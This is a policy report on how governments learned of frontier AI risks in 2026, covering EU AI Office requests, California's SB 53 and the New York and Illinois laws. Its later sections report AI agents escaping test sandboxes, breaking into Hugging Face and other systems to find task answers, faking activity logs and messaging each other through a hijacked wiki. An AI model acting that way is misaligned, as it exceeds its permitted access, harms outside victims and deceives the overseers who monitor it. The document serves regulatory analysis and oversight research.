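The Commission has published only a brief account of the year to August 2026. The AI Office "received information and held technical compliance dialogues", in which officials assess a developer's compliance and help it handle systemic risks better. The account doesn't give the number of notifications or of developers that sent them, and it doesn't name any model that a developer changed because of a dialogue.

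The Epoch AI estimates cited earlier put about 18 models above the EU threshold in May 2026, which is a rough guide to how many notifications to expect. The true number could be lower because older models have extra time. It could be higher because developers must notify the Office about models they are still training.

A public list would help to settle this, because researchers could compare it with independent compute estimates and point out models that seemed to be missing. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no deadline, and as of early December 2026 the Commission doesn't appear to have published a list. Confidentiality could justify leaving out a model still in training, but it is a weak reason to omit one already on sale.

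The other public evidence from that year suggests that developers shared information unevenly. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, that an official at the Office had found larger developers hesitant to share information, including in the mandatory summaries of their training data, while some smaller developers had been forthcoming. This is one official's impression, and smaller companies often have less to report. But it fits the theory of disclosure fairly well, because a large developer that stayed silent in March 2026 risked little when the Office couldn't yet fine it or restrict its models.

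The dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos model that spring shows what the Office could and couldn't do. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to its own new model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May but hadn't yet discussed access to its models, according to The Star's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once the enforcement powers began.

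Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). European officials may therefore have learned more about these models' hacking abilities from voluntary access than from any filing. But ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, and its tests help the AI Office only if ENISA shares the results.

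### The requests of 24 August

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office's first formal requests were dated 24 August and titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In the requests, the Office assumed that companies had used the year to work out whether they had systemic-risk models and to prepare their documentation.

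The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September without naming the recipients, and described the questions as a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

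The safety questions probably went to only some of the 30 companies. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety. Mätzler similarly describes extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55, which covers testing, risk reduction, incidents and cybersecurity. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had assumed that it would apply to only 5–15 companies, so most of the recipients were probably not frontier developers.

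Officials have described the subjects of the safety questions but not their wording. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public.

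Virkkunen said the copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

Companies must answer a formal request. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv. Cornelißen points out that false, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines. The risk of a fine is the main practical difference from the previous year's dialogues, in which a vague answer would only have led to another meeting.

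The Commission relies heavily on these written answers. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the AI Act doesn't directly empower the Commission to conduct interviews, take statements or carry out inspections, except when it takes on the powers of a national market surveillance authority. The Commission has wider powers under the EU's laws on digital markets and large online platforms. Under the AI Act, it can still check an answer by testing the model, but testing is a poor way to find out who can enter a data centre or how many employees can copy the weights.

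### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients. In the summer's best-known incidents, AI agents from both companies had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them, according to officials quoted by Foo (2026).

Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission hadn't sent requests to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen cites a similar Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies with no informal contact with the Office. The Commission said in September that it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests it had left them out of the first round of requests, at least for the safety questions.

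By October the AI Office had sent formal requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen confirmed this in an interview reported on 12 October in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), and added that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) also dates the requests to the two American companies to October. The Office therefore most likely sent a general round of requests in August, then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after informal contact had failed to answer its questions.

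Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, and that the Office judged those documents insufficient before sending its formal requests. Constantin attributes this to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and the Commission doesn't appear to have confirmed it. In October Virkkunen also said more precisely that the security questions covered whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of, which would be an obvious subject after the summer's escapes.

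In November the Commission was asking both companies for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies had been in contact with the Commission about the incidents for at least three months by then, but officials were still asking how many there had been.

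According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research activities, and lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption covers testing before release. Stanciuc also gives the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

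The outcome affects reporting as well as fines. If the exemption covers tests like these, the Office will again depend on developers to volunteer information about how they contain unreleased models, and could find it hard to enforce a request for it. If the exemption doesn't cover them, a developer's duty to assess risk starts well before release, and the Office has a good reason to ask for test results during that period, when it now normally receives none.

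### Why the Office had to ask

One explanation for the requests is that the information developers had already sent was not detailed enough. Another is that the system is meant to start with short notifications and follow up with detailed questions. Knowing which questions a complete set of earlier documents would have answered would help us choose between these explanations. The comparison below assumes a company that has signed the whole Code and met its commitments.

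| Subject of the questions | When officials described it | Where a signatory should already have covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft of the model | August | Safety framework and Model Report |
| Outside evaluators' access and advice | August | Partly in the Model Report |
| Monitoring of use after release | August | Partly in the Model Report |
| Copyright compliance | August | Copyright policy, kept by the developer, and the public training summary |
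| Whether a model can break out of its environment | October | Partly in the security measures of the framework |
| Number of incidents and their effects in the EU | November | Incident reports, if each event legally qualified |
| Changes in practice after the incidents | November | Updated incident reports and Model Reports |
| Whether new models are harder to monitor | November | Only if the developer's own assessment raised the problem |

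The copyright questions are the clearest case of missing information. Developers must publish a training summary without waiting for a request, and Virkkunen said the Office had contacted those that hadn't. The duty had failed for at least some companies, and the Office used the formal request to try again to get information the law already required.

The Office seems to have directed its August safety questions mainly at companies it had heard little from. Some of these may not have signed the Code, and others may have had only older models that weren't yet subject to the rules. A complete framework and Model Report should have answered much of what the Office asked. The questions therefore suggest that some developers had sent the Office very little, but they don't establish that the Model Reports were poor.

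Questioning the companies that had filed no notifications was reasonable, since a formal request is an easy way to keep companies from benefiting by staying silent. As in the earlier worked example, even a weak warning can justify a closer look, and a long silence from a company that should have filed is at least a weak warning.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence that the information was too thin is stronger but comes from one press report. Even if that report is right, the companies had volunteered the documents that the Office rejected, and those documents may have differed considerably from the Model Reports. The later questions were also about events that no Model Report from the spring could have described. In October, the Office needed a fuller account of the incidents and of what the companies had done since.

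The wording of the Act, however, supports the view that follow-up requests are a normal part of the notification process. Developers must keep their documentation ready for a request, which would make little sense if requests were a sign of failure. The Commission's preference for starting with dialogue also fits this view. Both explanations seem partly right. The Act was designed for officials to ask questions, but also for them to start with more information than some companies had given them.

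Filings and replies to formal requests are both developers' own accounts, and asking more questions can't fix that weakness. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and test results. Developers can be fined for misleading replies, but the fine deters them only if the Commission could discover the error, which requires testing and outside evidence.

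The Office may also be using developers' information in ways outsiders can't see. According to Uuk, on 16 November it presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Code's drafters had warned that nobody was responsible for this kind of work. The review could have drawn on the confidential forecasts that signatories must make about future models, or it could have relied entirely on published research.

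### Whether any filing has changed a decision

The AI Act's confidentiality rules make it hard to tell whether notifications give the AI Office information it can use. For instance, an official could have read a Model Report and persuaded the developer to add a safeguard during a dialogue, and neither side would have had to tell anyone.

The formal requests are the most visible decisions the Office has made so far, but the filings probably didn't cause them. The incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic had been public since July. The Office would almost certainly have wanted more information whatever documents it had received, though fuller ones might have led it to ask fewer questions or ask them later. For the other companies, a missing document often prompted the request. A register of notifications is therefore somewhat useful, because officials can question companies they know of that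 should be in it but aren't.

The closest precedent for the pace of enforcement is the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the largest platforms' duties began in August 2023 and that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. It later opened proceedings against other companies, including TikTok and AliExpress, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. An AI investigation in December or January would follow roughly the same timetable, so the lack of fines by then is very weak evidence about whether the reporting duties work.

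A formal investigation would be more informative than the requests, particularly if the Commission explained which documents it relied on. If it based its case on information found only in a Model Report or a reply, that would be good evidence that the duty had changed a decision. If it cited only what the companies had already announced in July, the public would still not know whether the confidential filings had made any difference.

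## The record of state reporting in California, New York and Illinois

By the start of December 2026, California's reporting duties had been in force for eleven months, but the state hadn't said how many reports it had received. It came closest at a legislative hearing in August, when a legislator asked the official whose division runs the reporting portal for the number and didn't get a direct answer. New York's and Illinois's duties hadn't started, so California is the only state with a record to examine.

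### Two public flows and two confidential ones

Under California's SB 53, developers publish their frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports. They also confidentially send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) incident reports and summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it would deal with a model that gets around oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer redacts anything, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for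 five years.

These public duties changed less than they might seem to. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for the state's portal, acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. A developer can also include its transparency report in the longer "system card" that many companies already release with a model. SB 53 added a penalty for breaking the published commitments, which is also the effect AEI credits to mandated transparency.

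Large developers must send OES confidential summaries of their risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell OES in writing. On the standard schedule, a developer covered since January would have sent two summaries by the August hearing and three by December. The duty covers only assessments that the developer has made, but a large developer can't easily claim to have made none, because its framework has to explain how it assesses the risk that the summaries cover. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, so outsiders can't check whether a company has sent any.

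The law, as published on Counsel Stack, allows a developer to amend its incident report if it learns more, but doesn't require it to. The state's only official account of an incident could therefore be a few sentences written by the usual 15-day deadline. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, must keep sending updates until the incident is resolved.

### Which incidents count

Each of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident has a condition that excludes many events an official might want to know about.

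| Kind of event | Condition | An event that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | It results in death or bodily injury | A foreign spy copies the weights and nobody is hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | The risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that could cost at most $900 million |
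| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury | A model escapes and breaks into another company's servers |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model misleads its monitors in a test built to see whether it would |

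The threshold for reporting is much lower for injuries than for property damage. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person breaks an arm as a result. The loss-of-control item doesn't apply if the model destroys $900 million of property but injures nobody. Damage above $1 billion could count as a catastrophic risk that materialised, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards that total.

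Deception is the only item that requires no actual harm, which makes it the law's main source of early warning. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, so a model that deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as hacking ability, could still qualify. The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. The law doesn't explain how large an increase is material, or who should measure it.

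In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies for reporting. The developer has to give the reasons it qualifies on the reporting form, so there is no obvious place to report a near miss. A company lawyer who is unsure whether an incident qualifies has little reason to file, particularly since OES would struggle to discover an incident that happened entirely inside the company. Members of the public can also submit reports through the portal, but OES does not have to review them.

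The duty also covers only frontier models. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. This already matters, because Anthropic's witness at the August hearing said that one of the models in the company's own incidents that summer wasn't a frontier model. She asked whether the compute threshold should be lower now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

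Late in the process, legislators narrowed the definition of an incident by limiting certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the committee's analysis. The same round of amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

OES could probably cope with a broader definition, because only a handful of companies are large enough to have most of these duties. A narrow definition is reasonable in that it keeps developers from having to report every odd thing a model does, which could lead OES to spend its time on trivial reports and miss a serious one. But the theft of a frontier model's weights is rare and serious enough that officials would want to know about it straight away. The injury condition doesn't filter out trivial thefts, and a developer may never learn that a stolen model has hurt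 someone.

### The hearing of 10 August 2026

Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company during a test. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), includes an exchange about SB 53 in which Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the OES Homeland Security Division, testified that his staff had launched a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. He said that OES "can receive" the quarterly summaries and that they would help it identify patterns of risk, but he did not say that it had received any.

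Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then asked him whether any reports had come into the portal. Snow replied that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information. But he said the OpenAI event didn't meet SB 53's threshold, and she didn't press him for a number.

The most likely reading of Snow's answer seems to be that no developer had filed an incident report. An official who had received reports could easily have said so, but Snow instead explained why the most prominent candidate wasn't one. He also told the committees that everything the public knew about the summer's incidents came from voluntary disclosure. But he may have been thinking only of incident reports, so OES could still have received many quarterly summaries.

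Confidentiality is a weaker explanation for his answer, because a count would not have revealed any company's secrets, and from 2027 the law requires OES to report aggregated information about incidents.

Snow didn't say which condition the OpenAI event had failed to meet. No one was reported hurt, which rules out the loss-of-control item. The deception item is less clear-cut, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a hacking test, according to Mission Local's account of an outside investigation. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, told the hearing that he couldn't yet classify the event legally because the company was still investigating. Snow may well have been right, but without his reasoning, other developers can't learn from the decision which events meet the conditions.

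Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that voluntary disclosure was probably more helpful to the state than what it would get under the law. She had good grounds for the second point, since OpenAI and Anthropic had sent witnesses who described what their models did and how the tests had gone wrong, and OpenAI promised a full post-mortem. Legislators would have learned much less from the four facts on the state's form.

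The first point is harder to assess because Bauer-Kahan's statement that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed could refer to the size of the models or to the seriousness of incidents. If she meant size, this had probably changed by August, since Epoch AI's estimates put three models above 10^26 operations in May. OpenAI had also treated itself as covered, telling a reporter in February that it was confident it complied. Bauer-Kahan also misdescribed the incident definition. She said loss of control was reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, when a single injury is enough. Developers could probably misread the definition too, since she did so as chair of the committee that examined the bill.

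OES was not yet ready to handle a serious report. Snow said that after the incidents his staff had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 and scheduled further meetings. They were also still writing standard procedures to give the state clear response options and involve the right agencies. These steps were sensible but came more than seven months after the duties began. If a developer had reported a critical incident in the spring, OES would have had to improvise its response.

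On the morning of the hearing, Governor Newsom announced a state program to use AI to defend against cyberattacks. Snow presented it as part of California's response to a changing threat and didn't connect it to anything in the portal. The hearing therefore gives no sign that reporting influenced the decision to create the program, and if it responded to particular events, the public ones are enough to explain it.

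### What officials have said since

An OES spokesperson later defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident should have been exempt. Newsom's office said that legislators had designed the law so that they could update it as threats changed. Neither statement included the number of reports.

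Some people who disagreed about SB 1047 now want a stronger law than SB 53. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. The vetoed bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have given the state more information than a one-off incident report.

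A Carnegie report by Ziosi and others reached a milder version of the same conclusion in November. It calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also names choices that the state has yet to settle, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Some of its writers also worked on the 2025 California report that inspired the law, so they had reason to present the first year favourably, which makes their concern about incident reporting more persuasive.

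The report describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, but so far California has mostly relied on trust, since the law doesn't let OES test a model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles for governing AI, finds only partial or vague alignment, and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk at all.

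The first official summary is due from 1 January 2027, when OES must start sending the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A report of zero incidents would settle the question that Snow left open. A higher number would be harder to interpret, because OES may also review reports from the public, and a combined total wouldn't show how many came from developers. With so few frontier developers, OES may also have to keep its descriptions vague so that readers can't identify the company.

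The annual report doesn't have to mention internal-use summaries, so the Legislature might not know whether any company has sent one unless it asks. The simplest improvement would be for OES to publish how many summaries it received and how many large developers owed them, neither of which would reveal a trade secret.

The Attorney General must publish a similar annual report on what employees have disclosed. The Department of Technology will review which models and developers the law covers, but no one is required to review the definition of an incident. However, Snow said OES would work with legislators if the thresholds needed to change.

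### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public compliance dispute under California's AI safety law came from the documents that developers publish. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

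OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in its tests. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public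 benchmarks for working autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

The public record doesn't settle who was right, but OpenAI's defence shows why a company's own rules can be hard to enforce. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI explained what it had meant. If a developer can interpret an unclear commitment when it becomes inconvenient, the commitment doesn't restrain it much. SB 53 requires a developer to explain changes it acknowledges making to its framework. It is less clear what the Attorney General can do when a company says that it changed nothing and was misunderstood.

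The law excuses false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. That excuse doesn't extend to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a developer that sincerely misread its framework might still be penalized. A court would have to decide what the framework required.

California's Department of Justice wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta did announce an investigation into the OpenAI hack that summer, but Mission Local's account doesn't link it to SB 53. He doesn't appear to have brought a public case under the law by early December. The maximum penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size, though a finding that it broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine.

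Even so, the complaint is the best evidence that SB 53's public documents are useful. Outsiders compared a framework with a safety report and found a possible violation within about a week, without help from the state. No comparable finding from the portal has been made public.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act at first differed from California's law in its definitions, obligations and penalties. The March 2026 amendment brought it into line, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". The Carnegie Endowment welcomed the result because developers wouldn't face conflicting rules. The drawback is that New York and Illinois both copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, three states instead of one will exempt a theft of model weights that injures nobody from mandatory incident reporting.

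| Gap in California's law | New York from January 2027 | Illinois from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have up to 15 days to report | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Thefts and escapes that injure nobody are mostly exempt | Still exempt | Still exempt |
| The state has no list of the developers it covers | Public list of large developers that have filed | Public list; a large developer can't operate a frontier model without filing |
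| No outside audit | None required | Annual audit from 2028 |

The shorter deadline is an improvement for the few incidents that qualify. If a developer discovers one on 1 March, it must report the incident to New York and Illinois by 4 March but has until 16 March to report it to California. A company that has already written the report will probably send it to all three states at once, so California could receive reports sooner without changing its own deadline.

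If a company doesn't report to every state, the states could share its reports with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York send confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This is one advantage of putting the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise seems an unusual place for it. Sharing would be most useful for internal-use summaries. Narayan notes that companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A state that compares several companies' summaries could notice when one leaves out a risk that the others describe.

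New York's law may miss some of these internal models. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains that the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A prototype that a company trained and used only in California might fall outside New York's law until its release. New York also lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53, so its officials will be less likely to hear from an employee when a company stays silent.

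Bauer-Kahan couldn't tell whether anyone was complying with SB 53, partly because California had no public list of the companies that had to comply. Officials in New York and Illinois will at least be able to use the register to see which large developers have filed, and to ask one why its quarterly summary is missing. They will still have to find any developer that never registers.

Illinois goes furthest with its annual audits, which check whether a large developer has complied with the framework requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to KPMG, and keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. An auditor with access to internal records could have examined OpenAI's evidence on autonomy in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which the Midas Project couldn't do. But the auditor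 might have reported many months after the release, and would have checked OpenAI against the company's own framework.

Large developers must also pay a proportional share of Illinois's cost of administering the law. This is a sensible way to fund the work because the agency won't have to compete with other state programs for money to hire analysts. But if only a few companies qualify, each will pay a noticeable share and have a reason to argue that the agency needs less money.

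There is little public evidence of preparation in New York or Illinois. In August, KPMG described New York's regulator only as "an office" that the state would designate within the Department of Financial Services. The office's tasks include updating definitions as technology changes, which would be valuable if that includes the definition of an incident. Illinois's emergency management agency must set up a reporting channel with the Attorney General. According to KPMG, New York's first annual summary of incidents would come in January 2028, a year before Illinois's.

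A federal rule could make much of this state reporting unnecessary. All three laws let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. In California, OES must first designate the standard, but according to the text on Counsel Stack, the standard need not require any report to California. If Congress or a federal agency created such a standard and OES designated it, a developer could comply with SB 53 while sending its incident reports only to the federal government. OES would need an agreement with federal officials to see them.

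## How governments learned of the 2026 AI agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, largely by itself. Governments learned of these events mostly from a victim, journalists, outside researchers and companies that chose to tell them, rather than through reporting duties. The European Commission has confirmed one formal incident report from OpenAI, which most likely concerned an attack that the victim had already made public.

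### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities, and ran the models in a "sandbox", a set of computers that should have had no open route to the internet. Agents stuck on very hard tasks used an internal server as a message board, found a way onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to those tasks. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

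The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report that OpenAI published with it, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses the message board and reaches the internet against the rules | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop | OpenAI's security responders |
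| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload the internal server | OpenAI's security team |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
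| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore told the authorities first, at least four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

No American law required OpenAI's announcement, but the company may have had little choice. When it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face would probably have soon worked out who was responsible. OpenAI's quick announcement is therefore weak evidence that a developer will volunteer an incident that nobody else could trace to it.

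A spokesperson said OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. EU officials have said they also heard before the public did. If so, they must have heard on 20 or 21 July, because OpenAI didn't know about the connection before then.

Further details came out under pressure. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the attack, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face then published a 23-page account, and OpenAI added seven points to its own announcement at the same time. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying the owners directly. The full technical report followed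 on 26 August.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation the same day. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would want that information. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI for information about how it handled the early warnings.

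### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement. It had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Like OpenAI, it told the European Commission before telling the public. Meta also disclosed a breakout that week or soon after, and neither company's incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

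Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's, since it seems to have come from the company's own search rather than a victim's complaint. The search also found events that would not have been reported under any deadline, because a deadline starts only when the developer notices something. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement encouraged other developers to disclose incidents, perhaps by prompting them to look or by making disclosure less embarrassing.

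Google took much longer to tell the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and that Google did not disclose this for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment.

### The wiki and the software registry

In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

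A week later, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

OpenAI argued that the industry had no settled standard for disclosing such behaviour, and said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world, according to PYMNTS. On 16 September it published its own disclosure framework and further cases. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Governments that relied on these publications therefore learned of incidents months after they happened.

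### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. The government heard in September, so OpenAI had probably known since August.

OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. It had published preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack the day after it made the connection. But Hugging Face had already announced that attack, whereas the Australian government apparently hadn't noticed the Medicare breach. As the theory of disclosure predicts, a company can more easily stay silent when nobody knows it has anything to disclose. Part of the difference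 may also be that the Hugging Face attack was more serious, as Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor.

A reporting duty can be useful simply because it gives a company an address to write to and makes an official responsible for reading what it sends. A warning sent to a public inbox could easily sit unread for days among routine enquiries.

### Whether OpenAI had to report to the EU

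Press accounts disagree about which event OpenAI reported to the AI Office. On 7 September, The Next Web wrote that the Commission had confirmed a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki or RubyGems. Euractiv's account is more likely to be right because it is later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that no RubyGems report had arrived, and Fischer and Presta also describe a report about Hugging Face.

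The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires.

Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to file the report at all, partly over the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

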